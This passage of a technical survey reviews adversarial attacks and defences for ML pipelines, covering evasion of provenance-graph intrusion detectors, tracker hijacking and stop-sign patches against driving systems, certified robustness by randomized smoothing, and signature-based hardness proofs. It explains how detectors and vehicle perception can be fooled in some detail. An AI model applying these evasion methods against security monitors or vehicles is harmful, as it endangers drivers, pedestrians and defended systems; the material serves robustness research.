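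The two systems also use different rules for raising an alarm. Goyal and colleagues' autoencoder averages the embeddings of all its nodes and measures the distance to the nearest normal graph, so extra ordinary activity dilutes the result. SIGL looks for the processes with the highest reconstruction errors. If a malicious installation had two processes with errors of 40 and 30 and eight others with errors of 0.4, adding a thousand ordinary processes would reduce the average error from 7.3 to about 0.5, but the two highest errors would still average 35, well above the earlier threshold of 12.

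The successful attack on the averaging autoencoder therefore does not show that SIGL would fail. Goyal and colleagues suggest that detectors may resist their attacks better if they evaluate individual nodes, edges or small parts of a graph. But SIGL computes a process's hidden state partly from the nodes that lead to it, and an intruder may control some of those. The intruder could try to make the malicious process easier to reconstruct, instead of hiding it among many other nodes.

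### Contorter and detectors that judge single nodes

In *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*, Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban tested an attack of this kind, called Contorter, on four detectors that judge nodes individually. For each malicious node, Contorter finds a similar harmless node that the detector confidently accepts, and gives the malicious node similar connections. In the white-box version, the attacker has the detector's embeddings and confidence scores but does not use gradients, even though the neural networks could supply them. Contorter copies recorded events, so it also does not have to turn an arbitrary embedding back into activity.

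Two of its four targets contain autoencoders. Magic trains one to fill in hidden parts of a graph, then flags nodes whose embeddings are far from normal ones. NodLink uses a variational autoencoder, which learns a distribution of normal processes, and flags any process with a high reconstruction error. NodLink's alarm is the closest of the four to SIGL's. The other two, Flash and Threatrace, predict a node's type, such as process or file, from its surroundings and flag the node if the prediction is wrong.

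The table shows the average share of malicious nodes that each detector caught in two sets of DARPA recordings, E3 and OpTC. The last column shows the share of harmless nodes that each detector wrongly flagged in OpTC during the attack.

| Detector | E3, before → after | OpTC, before → after | Harmless nodes flagged, OpTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 93% → 7% | 29% → 18% | 0% |
| NodLink | 83% → 11% | 66% → 3% | 4% |
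| Threatrace | 98% → 12% | 78% → 72% | 63% |
| Magic | 99% → 2% | 75% → 61% | 44% |

The attack lowered detection by an average of 59 percentage points across all the recordings. It had a much smaller effect on three of the detectors in OpTC, which Nasr and colleagues attribute partly to richer descriptions of files and processes. This is weak evidence of resistance, because Threatrace and Magic flagged about half of the harmless nodes there and so would have caught many malicious nodes almost by chance, while Flash caught fewer than a third of the malicious nodes even without an attack. NodLink was the only detector that caught most malicious nodes while flagging few harmless ones, and the attack reduced its detection to 3%.

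This is the strongest evidence against relying on reconstruction error, but it concerns NodLink, which, unlike SIGL, has no graph LSTM and monitors a whole computer instead of one type of installation. An intruder may have less freedom to add plausible activity during an installation whose normal steps are well known.

In a black-box version, the attacker did not know which detector was in use and could not query it. Nasr and colleagues report an average drop of 41%, although their results give an average of about 38 percentage points. Flash lost 20 points and NodLink lost 53. Hiding the detector therefore helped, but the average drop was still large.

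How well the attack would work on a live computer is less certain. On a Windows test machine, Nasr and colleagues carried out 80.6% of the events that Contorter had selected. Most of the others referred to missing files or to network addresses that no longer worked. They did not test whether the detector then missed the intrusion. The detection rates in the table come from edited graphs, so an intruder who could produce only four-fifths of the changes might do worse.

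### Replayed and adapted attacks

Flash shows how misleading it can be to reuse an old attack. Its published robustness test adds random connections between malicious and harmless nodes, following the general idea of the 2023 attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran that test on eight sets of recordings and compared it with two better attacks:

| Attack on Flash | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
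| Random connections | 85% |
| Random connections, with node descriptions updated to match | 43% |
| Contorter, white-box | 8% |

Flash appeared more robust under the replay than with no attack because the unsuitable connections it added made some malicious nodes more conspicuous. Updating the descriptions made the attack more effective, and adapting it to the detector helped far more. Contorter also added far fewer events on average than either alternative.

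Sang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) designed the detector *MirGuard* specifically to resist graph manipulation. They make altered copies of normal graphs by adding or removing nodes and edges and exchanging features between nodes of the same type. The changes have to make sense, so no edge may connect a file directly to a network address. The network learns to give copies of the same graph similar embeddings and copies of different graphs dissimilar ones. The detector raises an alarm when an embedding is too far from the nearest cluster of normal activity.

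Sang and colleagues tested every detector against the same five preset manipulations, which were based on earlier studies. Three were applied while the detector was running and two to its training data. The most varied of the three attacks on running detectors manipulated both nodes and edges at a combined rate of 50%. Under this attack, MirGuard's F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.87, while Flash scored 0.78, Magic 0.66 and Threatrace 0.49.

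This is good evidence that MirGuard tolerates such changes better than the other detectors do. But the changes are very similar to the alterations used in MirGuard's training, which also affected half of a graph, and the other detectors had no comparable preparation. Every detector also faced the same attacks, so none of the attacks exploited MirGuard's design. An attacker adapting to MirGuard would look for activity that moves a malicious node towards one of its normal clusters, much as Contorter did with Magic. The scores against preset manipulations do not show how well MirGuard would resist such an attack.

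Two detectors from 2026 add more stages. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, ProvFusion, which scores each node on its description, its place in the graph, and how plausible its interactions are. An autoencoder produces the score for the node's place in the graph, and a vote over combinations of the scores decides whether to raise an alarm. On recordings from two DARPA exercises, ProvFusion found an average of 24.8 malicious nodes with 6.2 false alarms, while the next-best detector found 7.2 with 136.5 false alarms. These are large gains in ordinary detection, but the intruders in those recordings were not trying to fool ProvFusion.

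Yang and colleagues compared the scores of Magic, which judges nodes, with those of Orthrus, which judges interactions, and found no malicious node with a high score on both. They take this as a reason to combine the two approaches, and for ordinary attacks it is a good one. But an adaptive intruder may have only one high score to lower for each malicious node, which raises doubt about how much the vote would help. Lowering that score could raise another, so only an attack on the complete system would show whether the vote makes evasion harder.

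Yan, An and colleagues (2026) argue in *ProvAgent* that the label "process" is too broad to predict how something should behave, since it covers both a program that displays files and a web server. Their detector therefore learns the normal behaviour of programs with particular names, files at particular paths and connections on particular ports. This could make it harder for an intruder to imitate an unrelated program, which attacks like Contorter partly rely on.

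Language-model agents then investigate ProvAgent's alerts by searching the stored graph for evidence, for as little as $0.06 per day. They can uncover activity the detector missed, but they start from its alerts. If an intruder raises no alerts, the agents may have nothing to investigate, just as malware that an early stage of a compound scanner misclassified never reached the emulator.

Yan and colleagues consider intruders who mimic normal behaviour, and argue that such intruders still leave causal links in the log. Goyal and colleagues' attacks also left those links in place, but the detectors missed the attacks because the links were no longer visible in the summaries. ProvAgent's finer profiles and its agents might recover some of that information, but including mimicry in the threat model does not test the finished system against a mimicry attack built to evade it.

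### Combining gradients with search

Gradients are easier to use against detectors in industrial plants, because many of the sensor readings are continuous numbers. A detector may use a recurrent network to learn how water levels, flows and pressures normally change, while separate rules check that the readings are consistent with one another. One rule might require the level in a tank to rise when its inlet valve is open and its outlet is closed. Such a rule outputs only pass or fail, so it has no useful gradient. An attacker who follows only the network's gradient can fool the network and still break a rule.

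An attacker could get past both the recurrent network and the rules by using the network's gradient to find changes to the sensor readings that mislead it, then using a genetic algorithm to adjust those changes until they also satisfy the rules. The attacker would need enough access to alter the readings before they reach the detector. With that access, the attacker could still use the network's gradient even though the rules have none.

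## Driving systems: from a fooled detector to a changed trajectory

A self-driving car takes new images many times a second and steers by them, so an attacker usually wants a system-level effect, meaning a change in the car's behavior, such as an unneeded stop. An error in one component may not be enough to cause that change.

### From camera image to steering command

A modular driving system divides the work among several programs. After the camera processes the image, an object detector draws a box around each car, pedestrian or sign it finds in a single frame. A tracker links the boxes across frames and estimates how each object is moving. Sensor fusion combines the camera's results with those of other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A prediction module extrapolates each object's path, a planner chooses a path for the car, and a controller turns that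 path into steering, throttle and braking.

The detector is normally a neural network with a usable gradient. The tracker matches and counts detections across frames, and the planner may follow fixed rules, so an attacker often cannot differentiate through them. Most early attacks used only the detector's gradient and measured success by the share of frames in which the detector failed.

### How a tracker absorbs errors

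*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019) describes the most common kind of tracker, which stores a position and a velocity for each object. In every frame, it predicts where the object should be, matches that prediction to an overlapping box from the detector, and corrects its estimates. Two thresholds protect it from the detector's mistakes. The tracker starts to track a new object only after the detector has found that object in H frames in a row, and drops an object only after R frames without a match.

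An attack's average success rate is a poor guide to its effect on the tracker. Suppose H is 2 and R is 5. If the detector misses a stop sign in four frames out of every five, the tracker never drops the sign, despite the 80% failure rate. The tracker drops the sign if the detector misses it in five consecutive frames, even if the detector finds it in the other 45 of 50 and so fails only 10% of the time.

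For video at 30 frames per second, Jia and colleagues cite recommended settings of 6 for H and 60 for R. An attacker who wants to erase an object then has to fool the detector for 60 frames in a row, or two seconds. Jia and colleagues say this requires a success rate above 98%, because fooling 59 frames out of 60 is not enough, and they knew of no attack that came close. If failures were independent, an attack with a 98.3% success rate would fool all 60 frames in a given run only 36% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster because a sign looks almost the same from one frame to the next, which helps the attacker.

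### Hijacking the tracker

Jia and colleagues found a much quicker attack that exploits the matching step. Their patch, placed on a car, makes the detector lose the true box and report a similar one slightly to the side. The shift is small enough for the tracker to accept the match, but large enough to give the tracked object a false velocity.

A simplified tracker might accept a detection within 20 pixels of its prediction, then correct both position and velocity by half the difference. Suppose it correctly places a parked car at pixel 300 with zero velocity. If an attacker moves the car's detected box to 280, the tracker estimates a position of 290 and a velocity of −10 pixels per frame, so it predicts 280 for the next frame. If the attack stops there, the real car is 20 pixels from the prediction and the tracker recovers. If the attacker instead moves the box to 260, the estimates become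 270 and −20, and the next prediction is 250. The real car is now 50 pixels away, too far to match, so the tracker keeps following an imaginary car that moves across the road.

The attacker searches for the best false position and then uses the detector's gradient to create a patch that produces it, so nobody has to differentiate the tracker. Attackers got past Kaldi's word search in a similar way, by giving it the sound units it needed.

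Jia and colleagues needed to fool the detector for only two or three frames on average across 20 driving clips. With three frames, their attack succeeded nearly every time, while an attack that only erased the box succeeded at most 25% of the time. At the recommended tracker settings, the imaginary car lasts for two seconds and the real one is missing for a fifth of a second. But they edited recorded video and counted an attack as successful once the real car no longer matched any existing track. The experiment had no planner or controller, so it did not measure how often a car would have braked or crashed.

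### Stop signs that fool the detector but not the car

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs from three published attacks, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detectors found them at each distance. To add the missing stages, they reproduced those detection rates in a driving simulator with a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo system and a speed controller from the open-source system OpenPilot.

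The most successful attack fooled its detector in 71.2% of frames on average, but none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. The car needs about 15 metres to stop at 30 mph. In one case the detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker was following the sign before the car had to brake.

The 71.2% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It averages results over nine distance ranges, and in the five beyond 20 metres the detector could not find an unaltered sign either. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. Part of the gap between fooling the detector and fooling the car therefore came from how researchers had scored the attacks, not from the tracker.

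Wang, Luo and colleagues then made two changes to how attackers design the signs. Earlier attackers trained their patterns on signs of every size equally. However, a camera with focal length f records a sign of width L at distance D with a width of s = fL/D. If the car moves at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign has a given size is proportional to 1/s², so small sizes are much more common. The first change was to train the patterns using this distribution of sizes. The second was to concentrate on the critical distances, between the point where the detector can first find the sign and the point where the car must start to brake.

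| Attack and detector | Detector fooled, all distances | Detector fooled, critical distances | Stop signs run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71% → 88% | 33% → 85% | 0% → 100% |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53% → 70% | 34% → 66% | 0% → 70% |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41% → 62% | 27% → 57% | 0% → 60% |

The last column averages over the speeds at which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign. With only one of the two changes, the averages across these tests were 20% and 28%, so the attacks needed both. As with tracker hijacking, the attacker computed gradients only through the detector and used knowledge of the later stages to choose what to aim for.

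One of the original attacks also worked when the car braked gently. In further tests at 35 mph, with braking at 3.4 m/s², it made the car run 20% of stop signs with one tracker and 50% with another. At 6.0 m/s², it never succeeded with either tracker. Stopping takes about 36 metres at the gentler rate, compared with 20 at the harder one, so the car has to react farther from the sign, where the detector is easier to fool.

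The later stages were less effective against attacks that hide pedestrians than against attacks on stop signs. A published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from detectors caused collisions in 47% of runs, and the redesigned version caused them in 82%. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) also found OpenPilot highly susceptible to patches aimed at its cruise control and lane centring.

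### Commercial cars that remember signs

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial cars. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the signs to fool two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. Of 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign type and car, 28 failed every time. The other two hid a stop sign from the same car in all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between research models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had reported consistent success against one commercial system in real driving, but success on one car is weak evidence about others.

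To find an explanation, Wang, Xie and colleagues then showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign stored. An ordinary tracker drops a hidden object within about three seconds, but these systems keep a sign's position until the car has passed it.

To see how this affects an attack, divide the approach to a sign into m periods, each just long enough for the car to memorise what it sees. Let fⱼ be the chance that the attack works in period j. If the periods are independent, then

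P(real sign stays hidden) = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

P(fake sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

A hiding attack has to work in every period, while a fake sign has to work only once. With five periods and a 50% chance of working in each, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and a fake sign succeeds 97% of the time.

Wang, Xie and colleagues used these formulas to rescore published attacks over a range of speeds and memorisation times. They found that a car's memory protects it from hiding attacks but makes it more vulnerable to fake signs. Even when the attacker knew the detector, the success rates of the three hiding attacks fell from 57%, 87% and 48% to 7%, 45% and 5%. A fake-sign attack from the same paper as the second of these scored 88% against a known detector. Against unknown detectors, the fake sign scored 64% and that paper's hiding attack scored 12%.

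The formulas probably make hiding look harder than it is, because an attack that works at one distance is likely to work at the next. Memory also can't explain which cars resisted in the road tests. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks tried on it, while the car that missed the stop signs had memory for them. Poor transfer between detectors may account for much of the resistance. The tests also took place at 5 mph, which gave the cars about 22 seconds to notice a sign from 50 metres away, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph.

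### Discarded errors and hidden gradients

A tracker that ignores a single missed frame removes some adversarial examples, whereas gradient masking leaves them in place and only makes them harder to find. If an altered image fools the detector but doesn't change the car's path, it is not an adversarial example for the car, however the attacker found it. This protection is real, but it covers only the errors that the tracker discards. The tracker's counting and matching also have zero gradients, so a gradient attack on the whole system could fail because no adversarial example exists or because the attack has no gradient to follow to one.

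In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three programs from a public driving competition in the CARLA simulator. In two of these, TCP and NEAT, a neural network proposes points for the car to drive through, and then a controller and a set of rules compute the steering. Adversarial patches in the scene changed the direction the network proposed, but the cars steered normally.

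Wong and colleagues then overwrote the network's proposed direction with a constant left turn, but the cars stayed in their lane. A stronger patch that produced the same output would also have failed, so a poor gradient cannot explain the resistance. When the proposed direction differs too much from the direction of the next GPS point on the route, the rules use the GPS direction instead. Once they switched off TCP's rules, their patches made TCP leave its lane. NEAT still resisted, probably because of its controller.

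But a constant turn is easy for such a rule to detect, and a smaller deviation might stay below its threshold. The attacker also could not interfere with the GPS signal. Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three programs, and a rule that corrects the steering angle does not prevent an unneeded stop.

### Errors that later stages pass on

Trackers and predictors have to respond to real movement, so an attacker can try to make an error look like movement. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a fixed pattern for the side of a vehicle. As another car approaches, the viewing angle changes, and the car's detector places the vehicle progressively closer to the approaching car's lane. The average error grew from 0.12 to 0.29 to 0.52 metres over three frames. In recorded street scenes with the pattern added digitally, this caused hard braking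 in 55.3% of cases in one modular pipeline and 62.2% in another.

The steady growth of the error mattered more than its size. When Ju and colleagues removed the part of the attack that enforces steady growth, the final error on one detector shrank by a quarter, from 0.68 to 0.51 metres, but hard braking in the first pipeline fell by more than half, from 57.5% to 26.7%. The attacker does need to know the detector, because patterns made for one detector moved the box by at most 0.13 metres on another.

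In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) exploited the same weakness in cars that share sensor data. A malicious participant moved the apparent position of a nearby vehicle by no more than half a metre per frame. The victim's tracker gradually shifted to the false path, and its predictor extended that path into a lane change. This caused unneeded braking in 75% of simulated scenarios. Existing defences caught fewer than 13% of the attacks because they check for larger discrepancies.

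A later stage may also be the easiest one to attack directly. *Adversarial Robustness of Modular Autonomous Driving Agents for Lane Keeping* (Dinashi, 2026) studied a lane detector followed by a neural network that chooses the steering angle. The steering network receives both the camera image and the detected lanes, so an attack on the image can bypass the lane detector. White-box attacks on the steering network quickly made the car fail, while attacks on the lane detector needed much larger budgets for a similar effect. Adversarial training of the steering network made the car safer.

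### Attacks on which stages run

Many pipelines do more work for some inputs than for others, and *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses this to overload them. In one of the paper's traffic-camera systems, a detector sends each person to a face recogniser and each car to a licence-plate reader. Processing a face takes about 10 billion arithmetic operations and a plate about 332 billion, so an attacker adds far more work by filling the image with false cars than with false people.

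Their attack, also called AESOP, measures how much computation each stage uses and estimates how much an attacker could increase it. It ranks the possible routes through the pipeline, then computes a perturbation that sends as much work as possible down the most computationally demanding one. On a simulated motorway-surveillance pipeline, AESOP multiplied the computation by 2,407, while the strongest attack on the detector alone multiplied it by 117 with the same budget. One detector-only attack even reduced the total computation in two pipelines, because the extra detections never reached the demanding stages. Without the target's gradients, AESOP still multiplied the computation by between 3.6 and 58.

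These pipelines used untrained models, so the exact multiples may not carry over to real systems. But Li and colleagues also built a traffic-camera pipeline from trained models, and its speed fell from 0.578 to 0.006 images per second. Limiting the queues between stages restored the speed only by discarding 96.7% of detections. They did not test a vehicle, but a car whose workload grows with the number of detected objects could have the same weakness and might then brake too late.

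### Modular and end-to-end driving

Newer driving systems often replace several modules with one trained model. *AD²* (2026) describes these end-to-end systems as fully differentiable from the sensors to the controls, which gives a white-box attacker a gradient for the whole task. *UniAda* (2026) used a single fixed perturbation to cause steering errors of more than 3.5 degrees in 96.3% of images. That figure measures the model's error on each image, not how often a car would leave its lane.

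*Off the Rails* (2026) attacks end-to-end planners that generate several possible paths and score them. Its patch had a 100% success rate against all four planners on one recorded drive. But a random pattern also had a 100% success rate against one planner without changing that planner's collision rate, so "success" did not always mean a more dangerous path.

An end-to-end system can ignore brief errors too. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) tested SimLingo, a driving program built on a language model that interprets images. They dressed simulated pedestrians in shirts with a flower pattern altered so that a detector would classify it as a stop sign. A single pedestrian never made the car stop in ten runs, although SimLingo reported more stop signs than usual. Two pedestrians standing still also failed to stop it. When the two walked alongside the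 car and stayed in view, it stopped in five of ten runs.

Persistence therefore mattered here too, but the adversarial pattern may have added little. The unaltered flower stopped the car in three of ten runs, and plain shirts stopped it once. With so few runs, the difference between five stops with the adversarial pattern and three without it could easily be chance.

The experiments on modular and end-to-end systems used different vehicles, budgets and measures of success, so they cannot show which design is more robust. An end-to-end model gives the attacker a more complete gradient and may lack an independent check on its output, but engineers can add such a check after almost any model. In Wong and colleagues' tests, a simple comparison with the GPS route stopped steering attacks that had already fooled the network.

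## Pipelines with provable or hardness-based robustness

Most of the resistance described so far has been inferred from failed attacks, and a better attack could still succeed. Some pipelines have proofs of robustness instead. Certified robustness means that no perturbation within a stated size limit changes the output, even if the attacker can compute gradients. Other proofs show that adversarial examples may exist, but finding one would require breaking a cryptographic scheme.

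### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, studied a pipeline that adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and outputs the most common label. If f is the original classifier, the smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the label c with the largest P( f(x + n) = c )

where n is Gaussian noise with a spread of σ in every input value. Earlier researchers had proved guarantees for this method, but Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can support.

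Suppose f gives label A to 90% of the noisy copies of x, and only one other label is possible. An attacker who moves the image a distance d also moves the cloud of noisy copies by d. In the worst case for the defender, f gives the other label to everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, because that is where the shift adds the most weight. The boundary must lie 1.28σ from x, because 90% of a bell curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations. After the shift, the boundary is 1.28σ − d from the centre of the cloud, so A keeps its majority as long as d is less than 1.28σ.

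With more labels, let p_A and p_B be the shares of the top label and the runner-up. Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. In the worst case, A's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ) and B's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). A still wins if d is smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32 in ℓ2 distance. This covers a change of about 82 brightness levels to one colour value, or about 8 levels to each of 100 values.

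The proof holds for any f, including one that is random, non-differentiable or a whole pipeline. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the method's black-box property, since the certificate depends only on the vote shares. This is useful for the one-number rounding system from the start, which accepts any x of at least 0.55 and has zero gradient at both 0.53 and 0.51. With noise of spread 0.05, the system rejects 65.5% of noisy copies at 0.53 and 78.8% at 0.51, which gives certified radii of 0.02 and 0.04. With a budget of 0.031, the certificate therefore covers 0.51 but not 0.53, where an adversarial example exists.

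The radii here equal the true distances to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues prove that this is always the case when a single flat boundary separates two classes. They also prove that smoothing then leaves every prediction unchanged, so the votes measure the classifier's existing robustness but don't increase it. But neural networks have irregular boundaries, and smoothing made them much more robust in the experiments.

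Nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly, so the software estimates them. For each image, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is about 3.8σ, so with σ = 0.25 it can't exceed about 0.95. More noise allows larger radii but makes the image harder to recognise.

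### A denoiser in front of the classifier

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on them. In 2020, Salman and colleagues avoided retraining the classifier by putting a denoiser in front of an existing one. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together can serve as f.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2022) uses a public diffusion model as the denoiser and a public image classifier, retraining neither. A diffusion model's noisy image has the form √α·x + √(1 − α)·n. Dividing it by √α gives x plus noise with standard deviation √((1 − α)/α), so the defender picks the α that makes this equal to σ. For σ = 0.5, α is 0.8.

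The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, the share of test images that the system labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best result before 2022 | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57% | 71% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 45% | 54% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30% | 30% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23% | 13% |

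The two-stage pipeline was far ahead at small radii and well behind at the largest. Its public models were trained on extra data that the earlier ImageNet systems did not use, which probably explains some of its lead. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, it scored 63.0%, while an earlier smoothed network that also used extra data scored 63.4%.

DiffPure removes noise in many small steps. Carlini and colleagues used a single step, which was faster and made classifiers more accurate on the denoised images. They suggest that each further step adds new noise and so can only destroy information about the original image. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found that extra steps lowered accuracy on clean images.

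Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out that a denoised image equals the clean one plus a multiple of the denoiser's error in estimating the noise. If that error is large, the classifier receives an image unlike those it was trained on. They use a method like PGD to find noise that makes the denoiser's output especially hard to classify, then train the classifier on those outputs. They report the best certified ℓ2 accuracy so far on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

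Newer work also tries to reduce the number of noisy copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and nearly ten times faster certification on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It does this by treating the model as approximately linear near each input and calculating how noise passes through it. That approximation probably fails for a pipeline with a rounding stage, so unlike standard smoothing, the faster method may not work for every f.

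*LipNeXt* (2026) certifies robustness without adding noise. It builds networks with up to billions of parameters and limits how fast their outputs can change as the input changes, so the certificate has no chance of error. It argues that even the 0.1% risk of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. For most systems, that risk seems a smaller problem than the attacks the certificate doesn't cover.

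### What the certificate leaves out

A certificate of radius R does not cover larger changes, and the radii are small. Changing every colour value of a 224-by-224 photograph by 8 brightness levels gives an ℓ2 distance of about 12, four times the largest radius in the table. On a CIFAR-10 image, the same change gives a distance of about 1.7. So the certificates are consistent with the successful attacks on DiffPure at ε = 8/255.

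The certificate also does not cover a sticker on a road sign or a megabyte of harmless content added to a malicious program, unless the change falls within the certified radius R. That radius applies to the input at the point where the system adds the noise. If a camera's image processor comes before that point and amplifies a perturbation, as in Phan and colleagues' experiments, a small change in the scene may exceed R by the time it reaches the classifier.

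The certificate guarantees that the label won't change within the certified radius, but that label may be wrong. The guarantee also applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input, whereas a deployed system uses a finite number and abstains when the vote is close. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet system took 0.15 seconds per prediction and abstained on 12% of ordinary images. In a car, abstaining could be as harmful as a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attack within the certified radius can push the vote towards a tie and make the system abstain much more often.

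### A pipeline that checks its answer against rules

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) give a different kind of proof in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*. Their road-sign system, KEMLP, combines a main network with 18 smaller models that recognise borders, arrows, digits and other details. Logical rules connect these details to the signs. Some rules treat a detail as sufficient to identify a sign, and others treat it as necessary. For example, in their set of 12 signs, an octagonal border implies a stop sign, and a stop sign must have an octagonal border.

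KEMLP learns a weight for each model and scores each possible answer by adding the weights of the models whose rules it satisfies. It then converts the scores into probabilities with the exponential function. Suppose an attacker makes the main network classify a speed limit sign as a stop sign, but the border model detects no octagon. If the main network has a weight of 1 and the border model a weight of 2, "stop sign" has a probability of e¹/(e¹ + e²), or 27%, and KEMLP rejects it.

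Gürel and colleagues prove that KEMLP is more accurate than the main network alone if the smaller models are good enough. In a simplified case with n models of each type, its accuracy is at least

1 − exp(−2n(a − b)²)

where a is how often a model supports the right answer and b is how often it supports the wrong one. With n = 10, a = 0.8 and b = 0.3, this is 99.3%.

This result takes the models' error rates under attack as given and assumes that, for a given true label, they make mistakes independently. Unlike a smoothing certificate, it does not cover every perturbation within a budget. An adaptive attacker would look for one change that fools several models together. KEMLP may make that easier than the independence assumption implies, because the same image-segmentation program, GrabCut, prepares the input for both the border and the content models.

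Parts of KEMLP are not differentiable, so Gürel and colleagues did not run a gradient attack on the whole system. Their "white-box" attack used only the main network's gradients. They knew the results might reflect gradient masking, so they added two black-box attacks, one using a surrogate of the main network and the other a surrogate of the complete pipeline. The table compares the main network's accuracy with KEMLP's on the same attacked images.

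| Main network | Budget (ℓ∞) | Gradient attack on main network | Attack using surrogate of KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 43% → 72% | 61% → 76% |
| Ordinary | 32/255 | 4% → 26% | 24% → 38% |
| Adversarially trained | 8/255 | 66% → 83% | 72% → 82% |
| Adversarially trained | 32/255 | 29% → 42% | 66% → 65% |

KEMLP usually helped under the black-box attacks too, and Gürel and colleagues conclude that masking is not the only reason for its robustness. The results support this conclusion, but only weakly. The surrogate was a single network with the main network's design, trained on the original images with KEMLP's labels, so it may have learned little about how the smaller models fail. KEMLP led by 17 points on clean images, but its advantage disappeared in the last row.

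KEMLP also raised accuracy from 5% to 87.5% on 40 stop signs with digitally added stickers, but these were existing stickers made to fool the main network. A stronger test would use BPDA through the segmentation step, or a query attack on the complete pipeline. It is unclear whether anyone has tried either since.

### When adversarial examples exist but nobody can find them

Cryptography offers the best argument that hiding adversarial examples could be enough to protect a classifier. Anyone with unlimited computing time could read most encrypted messages, but people rely on encryption because no practical attacker has that much time. A classifier might likewise be safe if its adversarial examples existed but were infeasible to find.

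*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses digital signatures to prove that this is possible for at least some tasks. Someone with a secret signing key can produce a short signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Forging a signature for a new message is infeasible without the secret key.

Their construction starts with any classifier h that an attacker can fool by changing a few bits of its input. It replaces each input x with three parts:

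(x, signature of x, encoded public key)

The new classifier first checks the signature. It reports tampering if the check fails and outputs h(x) otherwise. The attacker can change only a limited number of bits, and wins only by causing a wrong label without triggering the report.

Changing the signature alone does not help, because h still receives the original x. Changing x requires forging a signature. The attacker might instead replace the public key with one whose secret key they know, so Garg and colleagues protect it with an error-correcting code. In a simple code that repeats each bit of the key 101 times, an attacker has to flip 51 copies to change one bit. The codes in the proof are more efficient, but replacing the key still takes more changes than the budget allows.

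An attacker with unlimited time can find an x′ that fools h and try every possible signature until one works. The signature is short, so the result differs from the original in only a few bits. Adversarial examples therefore exist at small distances, but an efficient attacker can do little better than wait for h's ordinary mistakes. The classifier contains no secret, so publishing its code does not weaken it.

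The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Keeping the signatures short enough requires a stronger version of this assumption. Cryptographers widely accept these assumptions, but nobody has proved them.

A system such as a traffic-sign reader may have to give an answer even when it suspects tampering. Garg and colleagues' second construction handles this case with two labels and many copies of the signature. An input has label 1 if any copy is valid and 0 otherwise. An attacker can't change enough of the input to damage every valid copy, and can't forge a new one. However, the task is little more than signature checking, and the method cannot protect an arbitrary classifier.

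The first construction is more general, but it changes the task, since every honest input must arrive with a signature. A signature protects only against changes made after signing. If a camera signed its pictures, an attacker could still put a sticker on a road sign before the camera photographed it. Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification can have this kind of robustness.

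### Why a missing gradient is weaker than a signature

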